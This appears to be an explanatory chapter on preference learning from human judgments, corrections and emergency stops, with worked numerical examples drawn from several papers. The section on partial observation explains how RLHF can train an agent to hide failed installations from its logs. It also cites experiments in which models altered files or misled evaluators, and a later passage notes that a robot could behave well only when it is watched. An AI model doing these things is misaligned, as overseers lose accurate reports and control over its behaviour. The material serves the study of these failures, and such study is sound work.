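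Suppose two pieces of code differ only by a security flaw that lowers the reward of one by 4. If judges notice the flaw (β = 1), 98% of them choose the safe code. If they barely look (β = 0.05), the log-odds are 0.2 and only 55% choose it. Attentive judges would also split 55% to 45% between two pieces of code whose rewards differ by 0.2. The votes are the same in both cases, so a standard reward model gives the flaw only a small penalty.

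Judges' default leanings can distort the learned reward function without being detectable from the votes. Suppose that judges lean towards answers that sound confident, and that this adds 0.8 to the log-odds of choosing them. A more accurate but hesitant answer is better by 1, but judges give that difference a weight of only 0.5. The log-odds then favour the confident answer by 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If the same lean applies to every pair, Bradley–Terry fits the votes perfectly with a reward function that rewards confidence.

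Uneven attention, by contrast, usually shows in the votes. If every option has a single reward, the reward gaps from A to B, B to C, and C back to A must sum to zero. Xing proves that a set of rewards can reproduce the votes exactly if and only if the log-odds also sum to zero around every loop of comparisons. This condition holds when β is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, because β then only changes the scale, but it generally fails when β varies.

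Designers can fit Bradley–Terry to votes that fail the test, but the result may be badly wrong. In Xing's example, answer A has a true reward of 2, B has 1 and C has 0. For illustration, C might contain a mistake that is easy to spot next to B, which has the same layout, but easy to miss next to A, which is much longer. The table uses one of the attention levels that Xing considers.

| Pair | Reward gap | Attention (β) | Log-odds | Votes for the better answer |
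|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A against C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B against C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% |

The majority is right about every pair. But the log-odds of the votes, added around the loop from A to B to C and back to A, come to 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0 instead of zero, so no set of rewards matches the votes. With equal numbers of votes on each pair and C fixed at 0, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives A a reward of 0.98 and B a reward of 1.11. B's large win over C raises its reward above A's, although 60% of the judges who compared A and B preferred A. A policy trained on these rewards would learn to produce answers like B.

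More votes would not help, because the fit is already the one that unlimited votes produce, and neither would a larger reward model. Xing proves that if defaults can take any value, every reward function is compatible with the votes. If there are no defaults, the votes show which option is better in each pair that judges compared, so counting majorities would have ranked A, B and C correctly. But the votes still do not show how much better, which is information a system needs whenever it has to give up some of one quality to get more of another.

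Low attention also makes votes expensive. Suppose a learner knows β, knows that there is no default, and wants only to find out which of two options is better. If the gap has size δ and the learner accepts a probability α of getting the answer wrong, the number of votes n must satisfy

n ≥ 4(1 − 2α)² / (β²δ²)

For a gap of 1 and a 5% chance of error, this requires at least 4 votes when β is 1, 324 when β is 0.1, and 32,400 when β is 0.01. When β is 0, no number of votes is enough. For the security flaw, the minimum is 81 votes from judges who barely look, while the bound for attentive judges is below one. Doubling the judges' attention therefore helps about as much as collecting four times as many votes. If the outcome is close to even because nobody noticed the difference, another vote of the same kind adds almost nothing. This counts against the common rule of asking about pairs whose outcome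 is close to even, which is based on those votes being the most informative under Bradley–Terry.

Xing looked for failed loops in an older set of votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. Removing ties and pairs with fewer than 100 votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. Loops that no set of scores could reproduce made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average and would reach 4.2% less than 1% of the time. So Bradley–Terry does not fit these votes exactly, but the misfit is small, and the evidence for it weakens when ties count as half a win for each side (p = 0.06). Uneven attention is only one possible cause. The data combine different people asking different questions, and Xing acknowledges that such mixing can create loops even if everyone pays full attention.

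A second dataset allowed Xing to compare people's choices with a known right answer. In an experiment by other researchers, 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. How strongly their choices tracked the true difference in the bars' closeness to the target, which corresponds to β, varied sixfold from person to person. Gaze behaved like a default, in that when someone looked at one bar for a second longer than at the other, the log-odds of choosing it were 0.91 higher. That is nearly as large an effect as one full step in the true difference. However, people may look longer at a bar because they are already inclined to choose it.

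A single choice revealed almost nothing about the size of the gap, but response times varied with it. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. Xing suggests that annotation platforms should record how long judges take, to help separate near-ties from differences that judges have failed to resolve. The bar experiment gives only limited support for this, because the relevant difference was always visible. Someone who overlooks a security flaw may decide quickly, and the fast answer would then suggest a large and obvious gap.

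### When the judge sees only part of what happened

Sometimes the judge could not have noticed the problem however carefully they looked. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a case from 2017 in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but from the camera's angle it seemed to be holding it. The judges' approval then rewarded the wrong behaviour. Software agents create the same problem on a larger scale, since they do much of their work in the background and the user may see only a summary or a log.

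Lang and colleagues analyse what RLHF learns in such cases. In their model, the judge sees an observation, such as a log file, and forms a belief that assigns a probability to each trajectory that might have produced it. The judge then compares two observations by the Bradley–Terry formula, using the average reward under the belief formed from each. Standard RLHF treats the judge's choice as a comparison of the actual trajectories. It therefore learns each trajectory's apparent reward, which is the average reward the judge expects given the observation, and trains a policy to maximise it.

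In one example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs use the graphics card for computing. Installing the drivers is worth 1. Trying to install CUDA adds 10 if it works and subtracts 5 if it fails. The agent can also add a command that keeps error messages out of the log. Hiding a failure subtracts 1 more, because the user dislikes it. If the log shows only that the drivers are in place, the judge cannot tell whether the agent stopped there or tried CUDA, failed and hid the error.

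The table shows two versions of the example. In the first, CUDA installs successfully half the time, and a judge who sees the ambiguous log thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure. In the second, CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, and the judge puts the chance of a hidden failure at 90%.

| After installing the drivers, the agent | True reward, version 1 | Apparent reward, version 1 | True reward, version 2 | Apparent reward, version 2 |
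|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |

In version 1, the judge values the ambiguous log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. The judge values a visible failure at −4, so a failure looks better when the agent hides it. Hiding errors has an apparent reward of 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5, the highest of the three, so RLHF trains the agent to hide them. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation: the policy looks better than the best policy does, and the judge overestimates its reward by more. The definition concerns the effect on the judge's beliefs, so it applies whether or not the system intends to deceive.

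With these rewards, a judge suspicious enough to put the chance of a hidden failure above 5/6 would stop the agent from hiding errors. But in version 2, suspicion leads to a different problem. The best policy there is to stop after installing the drivers, since CUDA will probably fail. But stopping produces the ambiguous log, which the judge now takes as a sign of a cover-up. RLHF therefore trains the agent to attempt the installation and log the failure, which lowers the user's reward by 3.5 compared with stopping. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, meaning that the policy gives up true reward to keep the judge from underestimating it. They compare it to a doctoral student who uses a whole weekly meeting to prove that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

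When CUDA works less than a third of the time, RLHF doesn't lead to the best policy, however suspicious the judge is. Stopping always produces the ambiguous log. Hiding errors produces the same log when the installation fails, but the judge sees a success when it works. Hiding errors therefore always looks better to the judge than stopping.

Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these two failures must occur whenever RLHF settles on a policy that is not the best, as long as each situation always produces the same observation and the best policy is not tied for the highest apparent reward. For any policy, apparent reward minus true reward equals the judge's average overestimate minus the judge's average underestimate. RLHF's policy has a higher apparent reward than the best policy and a lower true reward, so this difference is larger for RLHF's policy. The judge must therefore overestimate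 RLHF's policy more than the best policy, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimate it less, which is overjustification.

The theorem does not establish how large these effects will be, and Lang and colleagues tested their examples only with simulated judges. But Lang and Forré cite experiments from 2024 that found similar behaviour in language models. In one, a model altered a file, which made a checklist look complete to a simulated judge. In another, models misled people who lacked the time or skill to check the models' answers and code.

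### Modelling what the judge believed

A natural response is to give the learner information about what the judge could see. If the learner can account for the two possibilities that the ambiguous log brought to the judge's mind, it can infer what the vote implies about each. Lang and colleagues show that this helps but can leave a new kind of uncertainty about what the judge wants.

In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent added the command that hides errors, and the true reward is 11 in both cases. Suppose a judge who sees the success thinks it equally likely that the agent did or did not add the command. The votes then determine only the average of the two rewards. They fit equally well with a rival reward function that gives 31 to a success with the command and −9 to a success without it. In version 1, the rival function gives hiding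 errors a value of 0.5 × 31 + 0.5 × (−5) = 13, and honest logging a value of −6.5. A learner that adopted this function would hide errors, even with a perfect model of the judge. Unlike potential shaping, this ambiguity can change which policy looks best even in the environment where the judge voted.

Lang and colleagues compared the two approaches in four simulated cases, including both versions above. Standard RLHF missed the best policy in all four. A learner with the correct model of the judge's beliefs found it in every case except version 1, where it hid errors because of the ambiguity just described. Version 2 had the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute the learner's success there to luck. In the other two cases, the votes were enough to determine the reward of every trajectory. They prove that when this condition holds, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only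 a small error in the inferred rewards.

These simulations gave the learner the judge's exact probability for every trajectory. Nobody could list these probabilities for a real judge, and real judges do not think about a log with thousands of lines that way. Lang and Forré instead describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or has a security flaw. Each feature has a reward, and a trajectory's reward is the sum of its features' rewards, weighted by how strongly each feature is present. The judge's score is the same sum, but weighted by how strongly the judge believes each feature is present. The learner uses the judge's beliefs to work out each feature's reward, then applies those rewards to the features actually present. In the robot hand example, it would attribute the judges' approval to grasping the ball, which is what they thought they saw.

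One example concerns a judge of computer code who sometimes misses security flaws. Using made-up scores, suppose the judge gives one valid program a 3 without noticing its flaw, and another valid program a −7 because its flaw is obvious. If the learner knows what the judge believed in each case, it can infer that validity is worth 3 and a flaw is worth −10, and correct the first score to −7. The method would fail without the second program. If the judge never notices a flaw in anything they score, the scores contain no information about flaws, and a reward function that favours flaws fits them as well as the true one.

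Lang and Forré's main theorem generalises the example. The scores determine the reward of every trajectory if the features of each possible trajectory are a weighted sum of the features the judge believed they saw in various observations. The judge can therefore make many mistakes, but must recognise each kind of problem at least some of the time. Prior knowledge can fill some gaps. In another example, a learner can work out what a child likes in a story from her reactions to four stories, or to only three if it already knows that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree.

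The method makes strong assumptions in place of the one it drops. The learner must know which features matter to the judge, which of them are present in each trajectory, and which of them the judge believes are present. So it must detect the flaw that the judge missed and know that the judge missed it. Lang and Forré also assume for most of their analysis that the judge gives numerical scores. Comparisons determine these scores only up to an added constant, which may distort the result when the learner applies the feature rewards to real trajectories.

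Lang and Forré relax the requirement to know the features exactly. The learner can use a different set of features, as long as that set can express every combination of true rewards and judge's scores that the judge's own features allow. They suggest taking the features from the internal activity of a large AI model, since other research has found that such models often represent human concepts linearly. To imitate the judge's beliefs, one could prompt the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier and less capable version of it. They describe this as the most speculative part of their proposal and have not tested it. A prompt may change what a model writes without changing how it represents the code internally. The model's internal activity would then still reflect the flaw that the judge missed.

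The proposal is simpler when the judge's only handicap is missing information. Designers could then train the reward model only on what the judge saw, such as the log, and give it the full record later, when it scores the agent's behaviour. In standard RLHF as Lang and colleagues model it, the reward model receives the full record during training, so it learns to link the judge's approval to events the judge didn't know about. The change removes this mismatch, but the reward model must then generalise from logs to full records, and how well it would do so is an open question.

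### When the machine has to guess as well

Lang and colleagues assume that the system itself sees everything. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study the opposite case, in which the learner has the partial view. A chatbot, for example, observes a user's words and clicks but not the user's goals or mood. The learner estimates these hidden facts step by step, using a model of how they change and how they affect what it observes. Because it has learned this model from limited data, its estimates contain errors, and it fits the reward function to an inaccurate version of what the judge compared.

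Zolnouri and Cayci prove an upper bound on the resulting error in the reward function. One part of the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. The rest depends on how accurately the learner estimates the hidden facts, and more comparisons do not reduce it. The number of comparisons needed before this second part dominates is roughly proportional to one divided by the estimation error, so halving that error about doubles the number of comparisons worth collecting. The proof also requires that the hidden facts change, and show up in the observations, in a way that keeps old errors from building up. They note that this condition can be too demanding in environments with little randomness.

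Their result does not address the CUDA log problem, because they assume that the votes follow the Bradley–Terry formula applied to correct beliefs. Their judge may not know everything, but draws the best possible conclusions from the record. Neither analysis covers the case where the judge misreads the log and the machine also misreads the user.

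## Corrections and the supervisor they assume

When a supervisor corrects a robot, they change what it did or is doing, and the robot treats the change as evidence of what the supervisor wants. The supervisor doesn't have to perform the whole task, as a demonstrator does, or wait for two finished attempts, as a judge does. But they have to be present, notice the problem and act on it. A robot that learns from corrections must therefore also interpret the absence of a correction.

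### Correcting afterwards and stepping in

Suppose the coffee robot has crossed the rug, and its owner later redraws the route on a map to go around it. This correction gives the learner two complete trajectories to compare. Jeon and colleagues treat it as a choice between just those two, so the owner's route only has to be better than the robot's, not the best possible. The learner's belief that the rug matters rises from 0.50 to 0.77, as it would if a judge had compared the two routes.

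An intervention happens while the robot is still acting, and the owner can't change what it has already done, so the learner can only compare ways of continuing from that moment. If the owner switches the robot off just before it reaches the rug, the alternatives are staying put and crossing. With β = 1, someone who cares about the rug stops the robot with probability σ(1 − 0) = 0.73, and someone in a hurry does so with probability σ(0 − 2) = 0.12. The learner's belief that the rug matters rises to 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.12), or 0.86. The stop is stronger evidence than the redrawn route because a person in a hurry loses their coffee by stopping the robot, while a detour only delays it.

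Someone who steps in also has to guess what the robot was about to do. Suppose the robot was heading for the rug but planned to turn at the last moment. The owner expects it to cross and switches it off. The learner knows its own plan, so it concludes that the owner preferred staying put to going round. Both kinds of owner would make that choice with probability 0.27, so its belief stays at 0.50, even though the owner acted to protect the rug.

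What the learner should infer from a stop also depends on how else the owner could have stepped in. If the owner could just as easily have pushed the robot round the rug, the learner should treat the stop as one of three options, alongside letting the robot cross and pushing it round. A stop then raises the learner's belief that the owner cares about the rug to only 0.73, because someone who cares about the rug would more often have chosen the push.

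Jeon and colleagues tested a version of this idea in a simulated grid with patches of lava, where a simulated person could switch the robot off or correct its path. When every possible correction led through lava, the person usually chose the off switch, and a robot that considered the unused option to correct it became more confident that lava was bad. When a safe correction was available, the robot could infer from the person's decision not to switch it off that reaching the goal mattered. But if the person chose at random between the off switch and a correction, a robot that treated the choice as informative learned a considerably worse reward function.

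### How a push becomes a preference

Robot arms that work next to people have long had controllers that let the arm yield when someone pushes it. Once the person lets go, the arm returns to its original path, so the person has to keep pushing. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017) instead treated the push as evidence that the robot had the wrong reward function. In the paper's example, a robot carries a mug too high above a table, and someone pushes its hand down so that the mug won't break if it slips.

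A push lasts a moment, whereas the reward depends on the whole trajectory. Bajcsy and colleagues bridge the gap by working out the path that the person presumably wanted:

ξ_H = ξ_R + μ · A⁻¹ · U_H

Here ξ_R is the robot's planned path and ξ_H is the path the method assumes the person wants. U_H has one entry for each moment of the path. The entry for the current moment is the force of the push, and the rest are zero. The matrix A measures how abrupt a change to the path is, and multiplying by its inverse spreads the push smoothly over the neighbouring points. The number μ sets how far a push of a given strength bends the path.

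Suppose a path has five points, and the robot plans to hold the mug 30 cm above the table at the middle three. The two ends stay fixed, as in Jeon and colleagues' version of the rule, and A penalises acceleration, as in the original experiments. If a person pushes the middle point down by 3 cm, the rule lowers the points on either side by 2 cm. The robot infers that the person wanted heights of 28, 27 and 28 cm, although they pushed the arm at only one point on the path.

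The next step is a Boltzmann model of the choice among all the paths the person could have pushed the arm onto:

P(ξ_H | ξ_R, θ) ∝ exp(θ · Φ(ξ_H) − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²)

Φ adds up each feature along a path, such as the mug's height, and θ lists the weights the robot is trying to learn. The last term represents effort, since people don't push further than they need to. Computing the full set of probabilities would take too long while the arm is moving. Bajcsy and colleagues therefore approximate it and derive a simple update for the weights:

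new θ = old θ + α · (Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R))

In the example, the heights along the intended path add up to 7 cm less than those along the planned path, so the weight on height falls by 7α, where α is the learning rate. The robot then replans the rest of the motion with the new weight and carries the mug lower even where nobody has pushed it.

The smoothing rule is an assumption about what people mean by a push. Someone who pushes the arm down to get the mug under a shelf may want it to come straight back up. Jeon and colleagues point out that this kind of correction gives no evidence about the goal, because every deformed path ends where the original did. If the robot is taking the mug to the wrong table, a push can only teach it a different route to that table.

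Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with ten people, all with technical backgrounds, and a real robot arm. In each of three tasks, the arm carried a cup and started with a wrong objective, which made it tilt the cup, lift it too high or pass it over a laptop. Each person tried every task twice with the learning robot and twice with one that returned to its old path. With the learning robot, people pushed less hard and for less time, and the arm's motion came closer to the intended one. On a seven-point scale of how well the robot had understood them, people gave the learning robot an average of 5.10 and the other robot 1.70. But they found the learning robot no more predictable. One remarked that after a hard enough push it seemed to "fall into another mode".

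The robot in this study had to learn about only its speed and one other feature, which the researchers chose to suit the task. With more features, the update becomes less reliable. For example, pushing the mug down may also bring it closer to the person's lap, and the rule then adjusts the weight on that distance too. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey and Bajcsy, 2021) later allowed for imprecise pushes by reducing such unintended learning.

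One correction can also depend on another. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) notes that earlier methods for learning during a task treated each correction as independent. If someone pushes the arm too far down and then nudges it back up, a robot that interprets the nudge by itself will conclude that the person wants the mug higher.

### What the supervisor has to do

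The participants in the 2017 study were good supervisors because the researchers had set things up that way. They stood beside the arm, had already seen both the wrong path and the right one, and had instructions to correct the difference with as little effort as possible. The study showed that a robot can learn from such people. It couldn't show how often people at home behave like them. Elsewhere, a robot that learns from interventions has to assume that its supervisor

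- is watching,
- notices the problem while there is still time to change the outcome,
- can do something about it, which may require a free hand or a switch within reach,
- and steps in because they prefer a different outcome, not because the robot startled them or because they were testing the switch.

Studies from 2026 give some idea of how well people meet the conditions about timing and motive, but in each one the researchers made sure that someone was watching.

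### When people step in

In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) studied 3,585 physical corrections by 120 people. Each person supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to put a coloured shape into the matching hole, and could grab the arm and move it at any time. The researchers had deliberately made some of the arm's paths inefficient or hard to read, and some ended slightly off target or at a hole of the wrong colour.

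Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether when someone steps in helps reveal their goal. If the arm is moving towards the red hole, a person who wants the blue one should object earlier than a person who wants the red one but sees that the arm is slightly off. They trained a model to predict when people would step in, given the arm's path and a possible goal, and then used Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the timing.

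The researchers combined this timing-based estimate with a second one based on where the person took hold of the arm and which way they first moved it. For corrections that began within the first 90% of the arm's motion, the combination located the goal more accurately than either estimate alone. When the researchers included corrections from the last 10%, timing made the result worse. Timing also added nothing once the person had let go, because people usually released the arm very close to the goal.

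Timing is therefore useful early on, but few people stepped in early. Many waited until the arm had almost finished, and corrections from before the 70% mark were too rare to analyse further. This matters for any method that treats the moment of intervention as a deliberate choice. Ghosal and colleagues' model of the emergency stop treats a person who stops the robot at the tenth second as having decided not to stop it at the ninth. If the person didn't look up until the tenth second, or was giving the robot a chance to correct itself, a learner using that model will still infer that they were content with everything up to then.

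Wang and colleagues also examined why people stepped in. They compared a model that used seven features of the arm's motion with one that used only the efficiency of its path, as a simple Boltzmann account would suggest. The seven-feature model better predicted who would step in. Efficiency helped, as did whether the arm was heading straight for the goal and whether it moved steadily. In an earlier analysis of the same participants, they stepped in sooner when the robot seemed more competent, and sometimes corrected it unnecessarily. A robot that assumes every correction reflects a fault would learn from these unnecessary corrections to change behaviour that was already right.

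### How good the interventions are

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) studied in more detail what people do after taking over. Eight people experienced in remote control supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks, such as picking up a can. They watched it through two camera views and could take control with a hand-held device at any time. People were in control for about 40,000 of the roughly 200,000 recorded steps. To judge each action, the researchers trained a separate, highly successful policy for each task and used it to estimate how many more steps the robot would need to reach the goal.

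Their score divides the number of steps needed after the person's action by the number needed after the best action in the same situation. A perfect action scores 1, and worse actions score higher. Interventions scored 3.16 on average, compared with 1.91 for human demonstrations. In 83% of the stretches under human control, the arm approached the goal more slowly than it would have under the reference policy, and in 30% it ended up further from the goal.

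Methods that learn from corrections usually assume that the corrected behaviour is better than the original. In this study, the person's action was better than the robot's in 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the person, compared with about 50% for picking at random. A learner that gives interventions the same β as demonstrations, or a higher one, is therefore likely to be too confident.

The scores don't show that people misjudged what they wanted. Demonstrations start from a fresh scene, whereas a person who takes over has to deal with whatever position the robot is in. Under the reference policy, only reaching the goal quickly counts, so a careful, slow movement is scored as a mistake. Tasks also often have several good solutions. A person may try to grasp an object from the left when the robot has almost learned to grasp it from the right, and switching wastes time. The study measured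 the quality of actions and did not try to infer anyone's reward function.

Teegavarapu and colleagues also found that the robot's latest action did little to explain why people took over. The action's quality was nearly the same just before a takeover as at other times, but progress over the preceding steps had usually stalled or reversed. A simple rule that predicts a takeover after a period of too little progress caught 61% of the real ones, compared with 45% for a rule based on the latest action. However, people took over in only 17.5% of the cases where the progress rule predicted they would.

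If people intervene in response to a lack of progress, the action that caused the intervention may have happened much earlier. Suppose the coffee robot takes a wrong turn into the living room, then shuffles beside the sofa for ten seconds before its owner picks it up. A learner that attributes the intervention to the last action will infer that the owner dislikes shuffling near sofas. It will also treat the owner's patience during the wrong turn and those ten seconds as approval.

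The researchers' own method relies less on interventions. It gives the robot a small bonus for the actions people take during a takeover, which encourages it to explore in that direction, but it uses a separate signal for whether the task succeeded. The bonus doesn't count towards the actions that led up to the takeover, since they made the person step in. When the researchers removed this separation, performance fell as they increased the bonus. On a task in which two real robot arms put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, the method succeeded in 50% of attempts, and the best existing alternative never succeeded. Preference inference can't rely on a separate success signal, because it has to find out what counts as success.

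### What a stop leaves open

With an emergency stop, the person doesn't show the robot what to do, which avoids the problem of clumsy corrections but also provides less information. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studies a common way of using stops, which is to train the robot until nobody stops it any more. This works only if every policy that avoids stops is also good at the task.

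Their main example is a simulated spacecraft that has to land. The supervisor stops it whenever it descends too fast near the ground. A policy can avoid being stopped by landing gently or by never going near the ground. An existing method that only tries to avoid being stopped learned to stay in the air.

Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative a supervisor is by the largest difference in true reward between any two of the policies that the supervisor would stop least often. If the difference is small, a robot that only tries to avoid stops will do nearly as well as the best of these policies. In most of their experiments, the simulated supervisor steps in when an action is worse than the best one by more than a threshold B. A more tolerant supervisor, with a higher B, teaches the robot less. For an owner who cares about the rug, going round it is worth 2, staying put 1 and crossing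 it 0. With B at 1.5, the owner objects only to crossing, so the robot can avoid being stopped by going round or by staying in its dock, which differ in value by 1. With B at 0.5, the owner also objects to staying put, so only going round is left and the difference is 0.

More stops from the same tolerant owner would not help, because none of them would distinguish going round from staying put. The researchers prove that no fixed rule for choosing among the remaining policies is right for every possible reward function. Their method chooses the one closest to a policy the robot already had, such as one trained on demonstrations. In simulated landing, running and walking tasks, the method did better than one that only avoids stops, especially when the stops were uninformative and the earlier policy was good. It also performed well when the stops came late, which harmed the simpler method.

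The missing information therefore comes from the earlier policy and from whatever its designers assumed about the people who demonstrated the task. The researchers confirmed this by starting from a policy trained only to avoid stops. That policy succeeded nearly half the time, and further training with their method barely changed its success rate.

All the supervisors in these experiments were computer programs that already knew the best policy and were always watching. The training signal is −1 when the supervisor stops the robot and 0 otherwise, so crossing the rug unwatched would score as well as doing the errand perfectly. If the robot can tell whether its owner is in the room, it can avoid every stop by going round the rug when the owner is there and crossing it when they are not. *Acting with and without a human to ask* covers the separate question of whether a robot has reason to let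 itself be stopped at all.

### When nobody steps in

In the off-switch model, doing nothing is a choice like any other. Suppose the robot crosses the rug while its owner is certainly watching and could stop it. With β = 1, an owner who cares about the rug lets the robot continue with probability 1 − 0.73 = 0.27, and an owner in a hurry does so with probability 1 − 0.12 = 0.88. If the owner does nothing, the robot's belief that the rug matters falls from 0.50 to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.88) = 0.23.

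This calculation requires someone to have made the choice. Let q be the probability that the owner is watching, and assume for now that it is the same for both kinds of owner. Silence can come about in two ways. With probability 1 − q, nobody is watching and silence is certain, whatever the owner wants. With probability q, the owner is watching and decides not to stop the robot. Adding the two gives

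P(silence | r) = (1 − q) + q · P(no stop | r)

For q = 0.5, the probability of silence is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.27 = 0.63 if the rug matters and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.94 if speed matters. The belief that the rug matters falls only to 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.94), or 0.40. If q = 0, silence is certain in both cases and the belief stays at 0.50. The last column of the table shows the belief after five silent crossings, assuming the owner watches each crossing with probability q, independently of the others.

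| Chance that the owner is watching (q) | Silence if the rug matters | Silence if speed matters | Belief after one crossing | Belief after five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.003 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A designer who leaves q out of the model in effect sets it to 1. Suppose the owner goes away for five days and the robot crosses the rug once a day. Each crossing multiplies the odds that the rug matters by 0.27 / 0.88, or about 0.31. After five crossings, the robot gives the rug a probability of about 0.003, although it has received no evidence. When the owner comes home and starts stopping the robot, each stop multiplies the odds by about 6, so it takes four stops to raise the probability above 0.5.

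Interventions don't have this problem. Only someone who is watching can stop the robot, so the probability of a stop is q times the probability that a watching owner would stop it. Because q is the same under both hypotheses, it cancels out of Bayes' rule. A stop raises the belief to 0.86 whether the owner watches all day or looks in once a week. A learner that doesn't know q can therefore still learn from stops, but it can't tell how much to conclude from their absence.

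The cancellation holds only if both kinds of owner are equally likely to watch. An owner who worries about the rug may watch the robot more often. If such an owner watches 80% of the time and one in a hurry only 20%, a stop raises the belief to 0.96, because watching is itself a sign that the rug matters.

A supervisor who is in the room can respond only if they also notice the problem in time and are able to act, so q should be the probability that all three conditions hold. If an owner is in the room 90% of the time, notices the problem in time on 70% of those occasions, and can reach the switch on 80% of the occasions when they notice, q is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.5. The late corrections in Wang and colleagues' study suggest that even an attentive supervisor's silence is weaker evidence than the q = 1 row implies, particularly early in a task.

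The inference also depends on what a watching owner could have done. If they could have pushed the robot round the rug as easily as switched it off, an owner who cares about the rug would have had even more reason to act. If an owner who is certainly watching then does nothing, the belief that they care about the rug falls to 0.12 instead of 0.23.

Repeated silences are not independent evidence, because people tend to be present or absent for long stretches. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the owner is at home and watching all week, and a 50% chance that they are away all week. The formula then applies to the week as a whole. Over five crossings, the probability of unbroken silence is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.27⁵ = 0.50 if the rug matters and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.88⁵ = 0.77 if speed matters. The belief that the rug matters is then 0.40, the same as after a single crossing, whereas treating each day separately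 gives 0.12. After twenty silent crossings, it has risen back to 0.48. In this model, even an owner in a hurry occasionally stops the robot by mistake and, if watching, would stay silent through twenty crossings only 8% of the time, so such a long silence is mainly evidence that nobody is at home.

A designer can also choose to infer nothing from silence. In *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a robot that passes ingredients to a person making a pizza. The person can press a button to approve or reject what the robot does, and the robot records this kind of feedback only when they press one. This suits the setting because the person is busy cooking, and earlier research found that people may give a robot less feedback when they are working alongside it. The robot fills the gaps by learning from the person's own actions,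 assuming that the same preferences guide how they cook and how they want the robot to help. In simulations, using both the button presses and the person's actions gave better estimates of people's preferences, and tests with real users showed a similar trend.

Ignoring silence has the same effect as setting q to 0. If the owner was watching, the robot gives up evidence and stays at 0.50 when it could have moved to 0.23, so it will take longer to learn that an owner in a hurry doesn't mind wheel marks. To do better, the robot needs a record of whether anyone was there, such as one from a motion sensor or a sign-in log, so that it can use a different q for each crossing.

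## What observed behaviour alone can show

The methods described so far all rely on the designer to supply a model of the human, such as an expert who makes random errors or a supervisor who is watching with probability q. Suppose a robot has no such model and only watches a person go about their day. It cannot ask them anything, nobody corrects it, and it does not know how good the person is at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that such a robot cannot work out the person's preferences, however long it watches.

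### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

The model of the person has two parts. The reward function R describes what the person wants. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy, and it includes all the person's skills, habits, biases and mistaken beliefs. The person's policy π is therefore p(R). The robot knows how the world responds to actions and knows π perfectly, so it can predict what the person would do in any situation. This generous assumption leaves the robot nothing more to learn from watching, so a lack of data cannot explain any remaining doubt.

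The robot has to infer the planner p and the reward function R from the policy π. Armstrong and Mindermann call a pair (p, R) compatible with π if p(R) = π. Their first theorem states that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that (p, R) is compatible with π. The proof uses a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives, so p(R) = π for every R.

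In the coffee example, someone who always goes round the rug may plan well and want to keep it clean. Or they may want their coffee quickly but have a habit they cannot break. The theorem allows any other preference too, including a wish to see the rug ruined.

The result can also be put in terms of Bayes' rule. To find how probable the policy is under a given reward function, the robot has to average over all the planners the person might have:

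P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p)

The robot has no values for P(p), the probability of each planner, so it has no likelihood to put into Bayes' rule. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that no set of facts can establish what ought to be.

This ambiguity is harder to resolve than potential shaping. An observer can often resolve potential shaping by watching the same person in other environments, but that may not help here, because the person's planner can be just as odd in those environments.

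A cautious robot might accept that it cannot identify the true reward function and look for a policy that does reasonably well under every possible reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann measure how well a policy does by its regret, the reward it loses compared with the best policy for the true reward function. They cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that for any policy the robot follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest regret any policy could have.

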